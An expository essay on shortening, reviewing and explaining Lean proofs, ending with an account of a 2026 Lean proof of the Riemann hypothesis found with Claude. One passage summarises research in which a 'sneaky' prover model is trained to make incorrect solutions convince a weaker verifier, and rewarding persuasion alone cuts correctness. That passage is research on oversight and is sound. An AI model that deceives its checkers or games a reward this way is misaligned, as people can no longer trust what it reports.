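Links between definitions help a reader see what a theorem claims, as they did when Shen and colleagues reviewed OpenAI's results. It is less clear how much they help a reader understand why the theorem is true. In Scholze's case, people had chosen the lemmas and given them sensible names. The helper results in the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem have no such names, so even a complete map of the proof wouldn't show which ones contain the ideas.

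## Shortening and reorganising a proof

A map of a formal proof can show only the lemmas in the proof. If the ideas are buried in hundreds of lines of routine steps, someone has to change the proof itself. Such changes are fairly safe because the kernel checks every new version against the same formal statement, so a bad edit can only waste time. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which a model proposes replacements and a separate program keeps the best proof that Lean has accepted.

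### From deleting steps to finding a new argument

The simplest change is to delete steps that the proof doesn't need. A program can remove a fact, run Lean again, and put the fact back if the proof fails. (The same method can reduce a contradictory set of constraints to a minimal one.)

Replacing a long passage with one library lemma, or with a tactic that does the same work, takes more knowledge than deleting unused steps. *LeanPolish* (Bourigault, 2026) describes a tool that deletes unused steps and tries up to 15 standard tactics wherever a proof finishes a goal. About 52% of the 33,000 edits that Lean accepted were deletions, and nearly all the rest replaced tactics.

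LeanPolish shortened one prover's solutions to miniF2F, a collection of school competition problems, by 19.7%. Running it repeatedly raised this to 27.5%, since one edit can make an earlier fact unnecessary. It shortened human-written files from Mathlib by only 0.27%. But it also shortened AxiomProver's Putnam solutions by only 1.3% and Aristotle's olympiad solutions by at most 0.5%, so some AI provers leave little for it to remove.

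One can shorten a proof that repeats a passage by proving the passage once as a named lemma and citing the lemma afterwards. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) found that proofs in Mathlib make 73% of the savings possible this way, while proofs in 96 projects from OpenAI's release make 31%. Part of the gap comes from automated tactics, which OpenAI's proofs use more. Among proofs that use no automation, the figures are 86% and 55%.

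Aryal also found that intermediate claims make 40% of OpenAI's proofs larger, compared with 13% of Mathlib's. An intermediate claim doesn't make a proof smaller if the proof uses it only once, though it may still help a reader.

Generalising a lemma makes it useful in more places and can also lead to a shorter proof. *Proof-Refactor* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the 1968 Putnam competition. A set of rational numbers is *compact* if it is bounded and contains every real number that its members get arbitrarily close to. The problem is to show that for any sequence of such sets K₀, K₁, K₂, …, some compact set of rationals is not a subset of any of them.

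For each n, we can pick a rational number qₙ that is within 1/(n + 1) of 0 but not in Kₙ. Such a number exists because Kₙ can't contain every rational near 0 without also containing the irrational numbers between them. The numbers qₙ converge to 0, so together with 0 they form a compact set. No Kₙ contains this set, because qₙ is not in Kₙ.

An AI-written Lean proof of this theorem had 86 lines, many of which proved from scratch that the final set is compact. Claude Code refactored it using a standard set of instructions, which reduced it to 84 lines. It moved the compactness argument into a lemma, but the lemma applied only to sets built exactly as in this proof.

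Fu and colleagues' own system instead wrote two general lemmas. The first is that any nonempty open set of rationals, such as all those between two bounds, contains a point outside any given compact set. The second is that a sequence converges to x if its nth term is within 1/(n + 1) of x for every n. Mathlib already has a theorem that a convergent sequence and its limit form a compact set, so the new proof is only 52 lines long and follows the informal argument closely.

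The most ambitious change is to find a different argument, which may need an idea that the old proof doesn't contain. The mathematician Heather Macbeth (2025), in *Proofs and the tools they use*, did this for a problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad. If a, b and c are the sides of a triangle, one has to show that

a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) ≥ 0.

Macbeth's proof starts from a different expression:

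(a + b − c)(c + a − b)(c − a)² + (b + c − a)(a + b − c)(a − b)² + (c + a − b)(b + c − a)(b − c)².

This can't be negative, because any two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third. Multiplying it out gives twice the original expression. Lean can easily check the multiplication, but deleting steps from another proof would never produce that starting point.

### ProofOptimizer

In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to shorten Lean proofs. There were hardly any examples of people shortening long AI-written proofs, so the team generated its own training data. A model turned solutions in ordinary language into formal outlines, usually of two to ten steps. The team made each step a separate theorem, discarded those that standard tactics could prove, and had Goedel-Prover-V2 attempt the rest. This produced 145,000 proofs.

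In each round of training, the model wrote four simplified versions of every proof, and Lean checked them. If the shortest correct version was at least 20% shorter than the original, the pair became a training example. The next round started from the shortened proofs.

Gu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, where the reward was the fraction of the proof that the model removed, or 0 if Lean rejected the result. With one attempt per proof, this version shortened miniF2F proofs by 64%, compared with 49% for the version trained only on its own examples. With the best of 32 attempts it did slightly worse (71% against 72%), because its attempts had become less varied.

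They measured length in tokens, which here are units of Lean code such as names and symbols. A long name counts the same as a short one, and comments and line breaks don't count. The model therefore gains nothing by replacing descriptive names with single letters or by choosing better names.

To shorten a finished proof, ProofOptimizer first removes tactics that do nothing. The model then writes 64 simplified versions, and the shortest one that Lean accepts becomes the starting point for the next round. The process ran for eight rounds on miniF2F and PutnamBench, with 1,024 versions in each of the last two. Gu and colleagues also used more rounds and versions to shorten four olympiad proofs that Seed-Prover had written.

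| Proofs | Tokens before | Tokens after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, average of 194 | 334 | 75 | 87.9% |
| PutnamBench, average of 75 | 1,468 | 811 | 57.2% |
| IMO 2025, problem 1 | 36,478 | 20,506 | 43.8% |
| IMO 2025, problem 3 | 16,377 | 7,907 | 51.7% |
| IMO 2025, problem 4 | 29,147 | 14,531 | 50.1% |
| IMO 2025, problem 5 | 8,658 | 4,002 | 53.8% |

The first two percentages give every proof equal weight. The total number of tokens fell by less, 78% for miniF2F and 45% for PutnamBench, because long proofs, which most need shortening, were harder to shorten.

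ProofOptimizer also left the structure of the olympiad proofs unchanged. Seed-Prover had split the four proofs into 234 smaller theorems, and ProofOptimizer shortened the proof of each one but kept its statement. Someone reading the solution to problem 1 still has to read 80 statements, including any that repeat each other.

The work took roughly 3,000 hours on an H100 chip per problem. Seed-Prover's proof of problem 1 had 4,357 lines. At the same rate per line, the same work on Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would take about 9 million hours.

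Shortening can make an argument much clearer. One Putnam problem asks for a proof that 22/7 − π equals the integral of x⁴(1 − x)⁴/(1 + x²) from 0 to 1. ProofOptimizer cut a proof of this from 1,097 tokens to 76, and most of what remains is one identity:

x⁴(1 − x)⁴/(1 + x²) = x⁶ − 4x⁵ + 5x⁴ − 4x² + 4 − 4/(1 + x²).

Anyone who has studied calculus can integrate the right-hand side term by term, and the last term gives π. On miniF2F, however, many proofs shrank to a single step, usually one call to an automated tactic.

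### Aiming for something other than length

*Lean Refactor* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing model, Gemini 3 Flash, with a searchable collection of 9,237 ways to simplify a Lean proof, rather than training a model to rewrite proofs. It shortened ProofOptimizer's miniF2F test proofs by 88.4% and its PutnamBench proofs by 70.4%. The two systems used very different models and amounts of computing, so these results don't show which method is better. On theorems from four projects closer to research, including Buzzard's project on Fermat's Last Theorem, the average reductions were between 20% and 34%.

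A shorter proof can take longer to check, for example if it replaces a quick argument with a search through every case. When Lu and colleagues chose methods only to reduce length, checking time on miniF2F roughly doubled on average, mostly because a few proofs became far slower. Choosing methods for speed as well cut the average by 30%. The shortened proofs were also more likely to keep working after Lean was updated. Of 194 proofs that worked in Lean 4.19, 166 of the shortened versions still worked in Lean 4.29, compared with 140 of the originals.

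Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026), in *ImProver 2*, trained models for three goals: fewer tactics, fewer library lemmas mentioned by name, and more separate subproofs. These goals can conflict. In one example, asking for more subproofs turned a very short proof about two systems of logic into a much longer one. Asking for fewer named lemmas can favour tactics such as `simp`, which may use many lemmas without naming any. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether library maintainers prefer the results.

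Fu and colleagues had a language model score proofs on qualities such as structure and readability. On 96 PutnamBench proofs, their system's refactorings averaged 4.19 and Claude Code's averaged 3.75, although their system cut the word count by only 6.5%. The model chose the same version as a human review on 75% of 28 problems, where guessing would give about 50%. On a smaller set for which they report comparisons with the original proofs, their system's version was judged better than the original on 39% of problems and worse on 52%, so it is unclear how often this kind of refactoring helps.

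### One theorem, three proofs

Suppose x is at least 3 and y is at least 2x. Then x + y is at least 9. The shortest Lean proof is a single call to `omega`, a tactic for whole-number arithmetic:

```
theorem total (x y : ℕ) (hx : 3 ≤ x) (hy : 2 * x ≤ y) :
    9 ≤ x + y := by
  omega
```

This shows a reader that the claim follows from routine arithmetic, which may be all they want to know. It doesn't show where the 9 comes from.

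The same theorem also has a low-level proof, which replaces the last line with this:

```
  apply Nat.le_trans (m := 3 + 2 * 3)
  · exact Nat.le_refl 9
  · apply Nat.add_le_add
    · exact hx
    · apply Nat.le_trans (m := 2 * x)
      · apply Nat.mul_le_mul_left
        exact hx
      · exact hy
```

Here a reader can see every fact about inequalities that the proof uses, which could help someone translate it into another proof assistant. But most lines don't state what they prove, so the reader has to keep track of the remaining goals or step through the proof in an editor to follow them.

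A third version states an intermediate claim:

```
  have triple : 3 * x ≤ x + y := by omega
  omega
```

A reader can now see that the sum is at least 9 because it is at least 3x and x is at least 3. They can also work out that if x were at least 10, the sum would be at least 30.

`omega` can prove the theorem without the claim `triple`. LeanPolish deletes facts whose names don't appear later in the proof if Lean still accepts the rest, so it would remove `triple`, the only line that explains anything. Bourigault doesn't claim that the tool makes proofs easier to read.

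### Macbeth's criticisms and declarative proofs

In her 2025 talk, Macbeth showed AI-written Lean proofs beside her own versions. Much of one AI solution was irrelevant, and she thought a common cause was that the models didn't account for how much tactics such as `linarith` and `simp` could do. A model may then write a page of preparation for a step that the tactic could prove without it.

One of the problems, from a 1987 American competition, concerns integers x and y with y² + 3x²y² = 30x² + 517. Macbeth's solution has three steps: deduce from the equation that y² is at most 517, conclude that y is between −22 and 22, and try all 45 values. A person can understand this plan immediately and leave the tedious checking to a program.

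Once AI systems have removed the clutter, Macbeth would like them to aim for proofs with few steps, each of which calls a standard algorithm "with a precise scope", such as one that clears denominators or solves a system of linear inequalities. A reader then knows what kind of work each step does without seeing the details. She finds this style hard for people to write but easy to read, and suggested that AI systems rarely used it because their training data contained few examples. She chose the AI proofs in her paper to criticise them, and they came from models that are now old, so they don't show how often current models make the same mistakes.

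Her advice resembles the style of *declarative* proof languages, such as Mizar's and Isabelle's Isar. In these languages, an author states each intermediate claim and names the earlier facts that justify it, and the software fills in the small steps. Authors can write this way in Lean too. If the last line of the third proof were `linarith only [triple, hx]`, a reader would know exactly which facts it used, and deleting `triple` would break the proof.

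The order of the claims also matters, because a reader may have forgotten a fact from two pages earlier. *Optimising Metamath Proofs for Human Working Memory* (Lindsay, Kaliszyk and Rizkallah, 2026) cites Karol Pak's work on rearranging proofs so that facts appear close to where they are used. Pak showed that finding the best arrangement is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every long proof, but software can still look for a good arrangement.

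### Getting a proof into Mathlib

Mathlib has stricter requirements than the kernel, because other people need to find its results and build on them. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) includes instructions for an AI agent that rewrites proofs to meet these requirements. The agent should state results as generally as possible and follow the library's naming rules. It should also give `simp` an explicit list of lemmas, because a bare `simp` is fragile and hard to review.

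*Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) describes how people review contributions to the library. Anyone may comment on a contribution and official reviewers can recommend it, but only a maintainer can approve it. Reviewers also check that the code is in the right place and fits the library's design. Two correct designs can differ greatly in how easy they are to use, and choosing between them takes an expert.

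A clumsy definition in Mathlib affects everyone who uses it, while a clumsy lemma in a finished project harms only that project. The definition also gets harder to replace as more theorems depend on it, so reviewers can't just accept whatever compiles and plan to fix it later.

According to *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026), review has become the bottleneck in Mathlib's growth. The main reason is that AI can write proofs faster than people can review them. Gauss needed five days for the eight-dimensional sphere-packing proof, but a reviewer reading 100 lines an hour would need 15 weeks of full-time work to read its 60,000 lines once. Reviewing also teaches new contributors how to write for the library, so time spent reviewing machine-written code leaves less time for training future reviewers.

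Xie and colleagues have used the history of proposed changes to Mathlib to build a test of whether language models can help review such changes. A model that caught badly named or needlessly specific lemmas would save reviewers a lot of time, even if people still had to judge the definitions.

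## Explaining a proof in words and testing whether the reader has understood

A proof that meets Mathlib's standards is still code, and most people who want to understand a theorem will never learn Lean. An author can also leave the formal proof as it is and explain it in a separate text. Because Lean has already checked the proof, the text can skip routine steps and concentrate on the ideas. But Lean doesn't check the text, so even a clear and pleasant explanation can misdescribe the proof.

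### Maps, levels and prose

A plain-language blueprint like the one Maryna Viazovska wrote for the sphere-packing project usually comes with a graph in which each statement is a point, with arrows to the statements that depend on it. Blueprints are most useful before the formal proof is finished, because a volunteer can prove one lemma without understanding the rest. The Simons Foundation describes how software engineers with a few free weekend hours worked through the blueprint for the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer as they get larger. At a workshop in June 2025, participants proved the remaining lemmas in five days.

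A blueprint can stop matching the code it describes. Verso Blueprint, the mapping tool that Lean's developers released in April 2026, reduces this risk. As de Moura explains, Lean checks the pieces of Lean code in its documents, but not the sentences around them. A blueprint for one proof may also be a poor guide to another proof of the same theorem. For example, the blueprint that Kevin Buzzard's team uses for Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't describe Claude's proof.

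In the 1990s the computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposed writing proofs in numbered levels. The top level has only the main steps, each step has its own proof one level down, and this continues until every step is obvious. On a screen, readers can open just the steps they doubt. Here is the theorem that xy = yx in any group where xx = e for every x, with only step 2 open:

```
1. xyxy = e
2. yxy = x
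   2.1. x(xyxy) = xe      multiply step 1 by x
   2.2. x(xyxy) = yxy     because xx = e
   2.3. xe = x            because xe = xxx = ex
3. xy = yx
```

This format suits someone who wants to check a proof, but it is less helpful to someone who wonders why the proof starts with xyxy, because opening more levels only shows smaller steps.

A program can also write prose by fixed rules. *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (Ganesalingam and Gowers, 2013) describes a program that solves simple problems, mostly about distances and continuity, and writes up its solutions, always producing the same text for the same problem. It has a fixed list of moves, and most moves have a sentence template such as "since [facts], [new fact]". A second stage removes repetition. If one sentence has just stated that x is in A, the next begins "Therefore, since A is open" without repeating that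 x is in A.

Ganesalingam and Gowers thought their program's proofs were hard to distinguish from what a mathematician might write, and they tested this in an experiment with readers. This is a good test of style, but readers can believe a person wrote a proof without learning anything from it.

The method works because the program searches much as a person would. For example, it usually tries other moves before replacing a word such as "open" with its definition. Applied to a derivation by an ordinary theorem prover, the same templates would produce sentences that are accurate but no clearer than the equations, such as "Since x(xz) = z, x(y(xy)) = e and xe = x, y(xy) = x".

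*Symbolic Informalization* (Ranta, 2026) describes Informath, a more general rule-based system for informalization, the translation of formal mathematics into ordinary mathematical prose. Informath can translate statements from Lean and two other systems into English, French, German and Swedish.

Even simple sentences can be ambiguous. Some readers take "every number is not even" to mean that at least one number is odd, while others take it to mean that all numbers are odd. Informath avoids generating such sentences. It handles definitions and statements fairly well, but Ranta describes its treatment of proofs as largely work in progress.

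Language models write much more fluently and can adapt a text to its reader. Claude Code proved in Lean that there are infinitely many primes, then explained the proof's structure in English. De Moura concludes from such examples that formal proofs "don't have to be opaque". Asking a language model is the easiest way to get an explanation, but the model can make things up.

People can write the explanation themselves, though it takes much more work. The system AxiomProver proved the main theorem of *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026) in Lean without human help. To write the paper, its authors had to work through the code and reconstruct the ideas, which they say took more than reformatting. *Chebyshev quotients, Demazure multiplicities, and Dyck-path models* (2026) describes the same experience with a later AxiomProver proof and adds that Lean proofs tend to follow whichever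 library lemmas are convenient instead of the clearest route.

Explaining a proof can lead to new mathematics. *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026) reports that one of its authors discovered a new mechanism behind a recent proof while preparing a talk about it.

### Explaining the machine's proof about groups

The theorem prover's derivation of xy = yx had ten lines. Here is one way to explain it:

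> Suppose xx = e for every x in a group. If an equation has x at the front of one side, we can move it to the front of the other side, because multiplying both sides by x on the left turns xx into e. Take any x and y. The product xy is also in the group, so xyxy = e. Moving the first x across gives yxy = x. Moving the first y across then gives xy = yx.

Writing this took several choices:

- It leaves out the assumption that two elements a and b do not commute. The prover used that assumption only to recognise when it had finished.
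- It turns the equation x(xz) = z into a rule about moving letters. The derivation uses the equation twice in its last few lines, so a reader can learn one idea instead of following two calculations.
- It omits brackets and doesn't prove that xe = x. Someone who has never seen a group might need both.
- It points out that xy is an element of the group. The derivation lists x(y(xy)) = e as a consequence of two axioms, without any sign that this is where the proof gets its main idea.
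- It doesn't mention shoes and socks. That argument may explain the theorem better, but the prover's derivation never mentions the inverse of a product.

The last choice is the hardest to defend to a reader who only wants to know why the theorem is true. That reader should probably get the shoes-and-socks explanation, but it would mislead someone trying to learn what the machine did.

### A good text about a different proof

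Ranta points out that a program can check the result of formalization but not of informalization. Suppose a model had written in the explanation above that we can move x across because every element of a group has an inverse. This is true, and the argument is valid. But the prover never used the axiom about inverses, so anyone who relied on the text to learn which axioms the proof uses would get the wrong answer.

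Hattori, Matsuzaki and Fujiwara (2025), in *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps*, measured how often a model describes a formal proof correctly. They had GPT-4.1-mini describe 1,242 steps from 38 Lean proofs. In some runs, it had to fill in a template for each kind of tactic, such as "By using [theorems], [goal before] becomes [goal after]", and in some it also received plain-language descriptions of the library results that the step used. A person judged every description.

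| Help given to the model | Correct | False | Too little information | Unnecessary information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates and library descriptions | 89.1% | 5.2% | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Templates only | 83.1% | 8.1% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Library descriptions only | 54.0% | 2.5% | 18.8% | 24.4% |
| Neither | 53.2% | 3.5% | 18.4% | 24.5% |

Templates greatly improved the descriptions but also made more of them false. Without a template, the model often didn't mention which variables or theorems a step used, so it had fewer chances to get them wrong. A low rate of false statements can therefore simply mean that a text is vague.

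Hattrori and colleagues then had the model combine the descriptions into complete proofs for 17 theorems from a calculus textbook. When it summarised the smallest subproofs first and worked outwards, they found no serious departures from the formal proofs. When it summarised all the steps together, 4 of the 17 texts contained either serious logical inconsistencies or reasoning that wasn't in the formal proof.

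Their score for mentioning a proof's key points hardly changed, at 0.86 with the first method and 0.83 with the second. So a text can mention nearly all the key points and still get the argument wrong. One text from the second method was supposed to prove that 0 is the greatest lower bound of the positive numbers. It ended by citing its "prior conclusion" that this bound is at least 0, which it had never drawn.

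GPT-4.1-mini is a small model that newer ones have long surpassed, so these error rates probably overstate how often current models make mistakes in textbook calculus. They are weak evidence of how often models make mistakes in research proofs, which are much longer.

*AIProver* (2026) instructs a model that translates Lean proofs into prose not to invent facts and to put faithfulness before elegance. These instructions may well help, but they don't check whether the prose matches the proof. They also forbid the model to mention Lean or the names of tactics, which makes the prose more natural but removes clues that would help a reader compare it with the code.

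### Checking an explanation

One check is to link every sentence to the lines of the formal proof it describes. *Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for short university-level proofs. Given a written proof, Claude Code writes a Lean version with the same steps, and another model links the two.

Readers can then choose a number and see each step worked out for it. For example, one theorem is that x² − 1 is not prime if x is greater than 2, and the proof factors x² − 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1). If a reader sets x to 2, the result is 3, which is prime, and the interface marks the claims that have become false. The reader can then easily see that the proof needs x > 2 because otherwise x − 1 could be 1.

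Readers can also click on a claim to see which earlier steps it uses. Kambhamettu and colleagues give figures for only one proof, in which the system found 19 of the 22 connections between steps. The system has more trouble when the text and the Lean proof prove a theorem in different ways. For the theorem that 8 divides n² − 1 when n is odd, the text factored n² − 1 as (n + 1)(n − 1), while the Lean proof replaced n with 2k + 1. The researchers warn that wrong calculations could gain "unwarranted credibility" from the formal proof behind them.

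A link shows a reader where to check a sentence, but doesn't guarantee that the sentence is accurate. In the group example, the sentence about moving letters would link to x(xz) = z. A reader who followed the link would find that this equation depends on associativity, ex = x and xx = e, so the claim about using the inverse axiom must be wrong.

Another check is to translate the explanation back into Lean without looking at the original code, then compare the two formal proofs. If the new proof uses the inverse axiom and the old one doesn't, the explanation has probably changed the argument.

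Several projects provide parts of this check. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) formalizes proofs from Euclid's *Elements* by splitting the text into segments, so that each step in the prose matches a formal step. *FaithSieve* (2026) has a model compare individual steps with their Lean translations and score whether the two have the same objects, direction of implication, assumptions and conclusions. It rejects the match if any critical point scores low, even if the total is high.

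*Verifiable Auto-Formalization of Mathematics Using a Relaxed Natural Formal Language* (2026) instead translates a proof into a formal language that resembles prose. Each inference the proof's author left unstated becomes a separate gap for a program to verify. This should help with explanations that skip the hardest step, because the program would have to prove that step itself.

Checking a text by translating it back into formal language can wrongly reject a correct one. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks written proofs by formalizing them. Experts reviewed 137 proofs from its user studies and found 56 fully correct. The system had marked 11 of these as containing an error and another 4 as incomplete, so it rejected about 27% of the correct proofs. It seldom missed a faulty proof. A failed translation is therefore a reason to reread a passage, but it doesn't prove the passage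 wrong.

A model might also fix a mistake in the text while translating it into Lean. The Lean proof would then pass even though the original sentence was false, so someone should compare the individual steps as well as the final result.

The simplest check is to give the text to a reader who hasn't seen the formal proof and ask them to justify every sentence. A model can do this at little cost, preferably one that didn't write the text. But GPT-6 Astra overlooked a missing condition when comparing a single formal statement with a paper, so a model's approval of a whole explanation is fairly weak evidence. One can measure how careful a reader is by planting a few mistakes in a copy of the text and counting how many the reader finds.

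### Questions that test understanding

An accurate explanation can still leave its reader none the wiser. In 2012 Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos and four colleagues in mathematics education published a model for testing whether students understand a proof. It covers seven aspects of understanding. Here is a question on each for the explanation of the group theorem:

| Aspect | Question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
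| Meaning | Which rearrangements of three books satisfy xx = e? | Doing nothing, and the three that swap two books. |
| Status of a claim | Does the proof assume that xyxy = e? | No, it follows from applying xx = e to the element xy. |
| Justification | Why does xyxy = e imply yxy = x? | Multiply both sides by x on the left. |
| Main idea | What is the proof in one sentence? | Apply the assumption to xy, then move two letters across. |
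| Structure | What does the rule about moving letters do? | It turns xyxy = e into xy = yx in two moves. |
| Transfer | Suppose we know only that xx, yy and xyxy equal e for one particular pair. Does xy = yx? | Yes, because the proof uses nothing else about the group's elements. |
| Examples | Let x swap the left pair of books and y the right pair. Where does the proof fail? | At xyxy = e, which is false for these two swaps. |

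The first three questions are about single terms or steps, so a reader could answer them without understanding how the proof fits together. The last two are the hardest to answer from memory, unless the explanation already contains the answers.

Kambhamettu and colleagues used questions based on this model to test their linked proofs on 16 computer science students. Each student had 15 minutes to study one pair of theorems with the linked proofs, and another 15 minutes to study a different pair with ordinary text and Google's chatbot Gemini. They then answered questions from memory.

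Answers about the linked proofs scored 2.59 out of 3 on average, compared with 1.67 for the others. An instructor who didn't know which tool the students had used preferred the proof descriptions written after using the linked version in 77.5% of comparisons for one task and 90% for the other. But students who used the linked version were no better at putting shuffled steps back in order, so it didn't seem to help them remember the sequence.

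One theorem was that the product of four consecutive whole numbers, plus 1, is always a square. For example, 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 + 1 = 25. Asked how to generalise this, a student who had used the linked proof suggested changing the spacing between the numbers and adjusting the added constant. A student who had used the chatbot thought the constant would still be 1. If the numbers are 2 apart, however, the constant must be 16, as in 1 × 3 × 5 × 7 + 16 = 11².

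The result is encouraging, but the study was small, used short proofs, and didn't test what students remembered later. It also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from Lean. Students tried about 11 examples each with the linked proofs but asked Gemini only about 3 questions, so being able to try examples quickly may have helped most. For proofs about whole numbers, a developer could provide much of that ability with an ordinary calculator.

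### Training models to write text that people can check

Developers could also train a model to write more clearly from the start. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using models related to GPT-4 and school mathematics problems with known answers.

A model was first rewarded only for correct answers. It solved more problems, but its solutions became longer, often solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People hired to judge whether the solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each, became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

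Kirchner and colleagues then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Each round had two stages:

1. The researchers trained the verifier to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. They trained the prover in two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it earned a high reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. As a "sneaky" prover, it earned a high reward for incorrect solutions that did so.

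The next verifier also learned from the sneaky prover's solutions, so it became harder to fool. Over several rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those of the original model. It still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

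Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than the one in the main experiment. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become more robust, and the prover's solutions were hard to read.

People found the sneaky prover's mistakes harder to spot in later rounds. This result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues admit had design flaws, but it fits the rest of the experiment. The researchers also tried rewarding a prover only for convincing the verifier. This could reduce the share of correct solutions to below 20% when the verifier came from an early round. A reward for clarity could fail in the same way.

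These experiments measured whether people could tell right solutions from wrong ones in 45 seconds. That ability is useful for school problems, but Lean already checks whether formal proofs are correct. A verifier used to train a model to explain Lean proofs would have to detect where the text and the proof disagree, or answer comprehension questions after reading the text. Both tasks are harder to score than a numerical answer.

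Kirchner and colleagues suggested separating a model's reasoning from the text that shows its answer is correct, so that the model doesn't have to solve fewer problems to be readable. Work with Lean now often separates the two. A system can search by any method, and a model writes the explanation once Lean has accepted the proof. This separation brings back the risk that the explanation describes a different proof from the one Lean accepted.

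### Readers who only feel they understand

A clear text can make people feel they understand more than a test would show. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people rated their understanding of everyday devices, such as zips, lower after trying to explain how the devices worked. Something similar may happen with proofs. Lara Alcock and Nicola Wilkinson created *e-Proofs*, videos that highlight parts of a proof and connect each claim to the claims it depends on. Students liked them, but Kambhamettu and colleagues note that the videos did not measurably improve comprehension.

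Asking readers whether an explanation was clear is therefore not enough. Asking them to describe the proof is better, but graders can disagree about how much understanding a description shows. In the study of linked proofs, two graders agreed closely on how detailed the descriptions were (0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement), but much less on how much understanding the descriptions showed (0.56).

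For the proof about four consecutive numbers, the instructor in that study preferred a description that repeated most of the algebra. The other description explained in words how to pair the outer and inner numbers, write one product in terms of the other and factor the result. The instructor found this imprecise, which is fair, but it contains the main idea. A student could have written the preferred answer by memorising the algebra.

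Questions about changed assumptions are harder to answer by memorising. Nobody may understand a new machine-written proof well enough to write such questions and mark the answers, but theorem provers can help. Someone who understands the group proof should be able to predict that the theorem survives if we drop the axiom about inverses, and fails if we replace xx = e with xxx = e. A prover can confirm the first prediction with a proof, and the group of 27 elements confirms the second as a counterexample. If a reader's predictions are no better than guesses, the explanation hasn't worked, even if the reader found it clear.

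## The Riemann hypothesis proof of 2026, step by step

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He posted it on his website with a four-page note instead of a paper. Outside checkers accepted the proof within a day, and less than a week later his colleagues had cut it to under a hundredth of its length. By the end of the month there were about 3,000 pages of explanation, but nobody had reported reading any version of the proof in full.

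Few people had expected a proof so soon. Just before the announcement, forecasts on the website Metaculus still pointed to 2035, as thezvi notes.

### What the theorem says about primes

The hypothesis is about the zeros of the zeta function, but it has an equivalent form about primes. That form uses a sum that includes log p for every power of a prime p up to X. When X is 10, the numbers 2, 4 and 8 each contribute log 2, the numbers 3 and 9 each contribute log 3, and 5 and 7 contribute log 5 and log 7. The total is log 2,520, or about 7.8. When X is 100, the total is about 94.

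This total, the *von Mangoldt sum*, stays close to X. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when the difference between the sum and X grows no faster than √X, ignoring factors that grow more slowly than any power of X. For example, when X is 10¹⁶, √X is 10⁸.

Alpöge's proof also covers *Dirichlet L-functions*, sums like the one for zeta but with a repeating pattern of signs or other factors. One of them, 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …, helps mathematicians compare the primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 with those that leave remainder 3. The proof covers every such function but not the wider families about which mathematicians have made similar conjectures, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

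### What Alpöge did and what he credits to Claude

The timeline in Alpöge's note runs from October 6 to November 16. The decisive step came on November 15, when he and Claude combined several methods, and the generalised version followed a day later, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

The proof derives from one that Sergei Stepanov gave in 1969 for a simpler problem about counting solutions of equations. In arithmetic modulo 5, where only the remainder after division by 5 matters, the equation y² = x³ − x has 7 solutions. Modulo any prime p, the number of solutions differs from p by at most 2√p, which is about 4.5 when p is 5. The √p in this bound corresponds to the √X in the Riemann hypothesis.

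Stepanov's method uses the *multiplicity* of a polynomial's zeros. A polynomial of degree 12 has at most 12 zeros, but if each is a triple zero, like the zero of (x − 2)³ at 2, it has at most 4. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a zero of high multiplicity at every solution, which limits how many solutions there can be. Differentiating a polynomial reveals the multiplicity of its zeros, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number.

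Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, one of them new even there. In the passages thezvi quotes, Alpöge writes that he guided the work to the corresponding case for whole numbers. The simpler setting suggested using a chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, with each lift standing in for one extra order of multiplicity. Claude proposed that the chain should have length √X. Alpöge calls this one of tens of such contributions and writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line."

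Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports a footnote in which he writes that he isn't yet an expert in the parts of the proof Claude worked out, and that his description of them, which he took from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that one area he hasn't mastered is higher-rank automorphic forms, a large class of symmetric functions.

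The only evidence for the division of credit is Alpöge's own account, and he works for the company that sells Claude. The announcement didn't identify the version of Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Who had the ideas doesn't affect whether the proof is correct, but the note doesn't provide enough evidence to establish what Claude could do without a number theorist guiding it.

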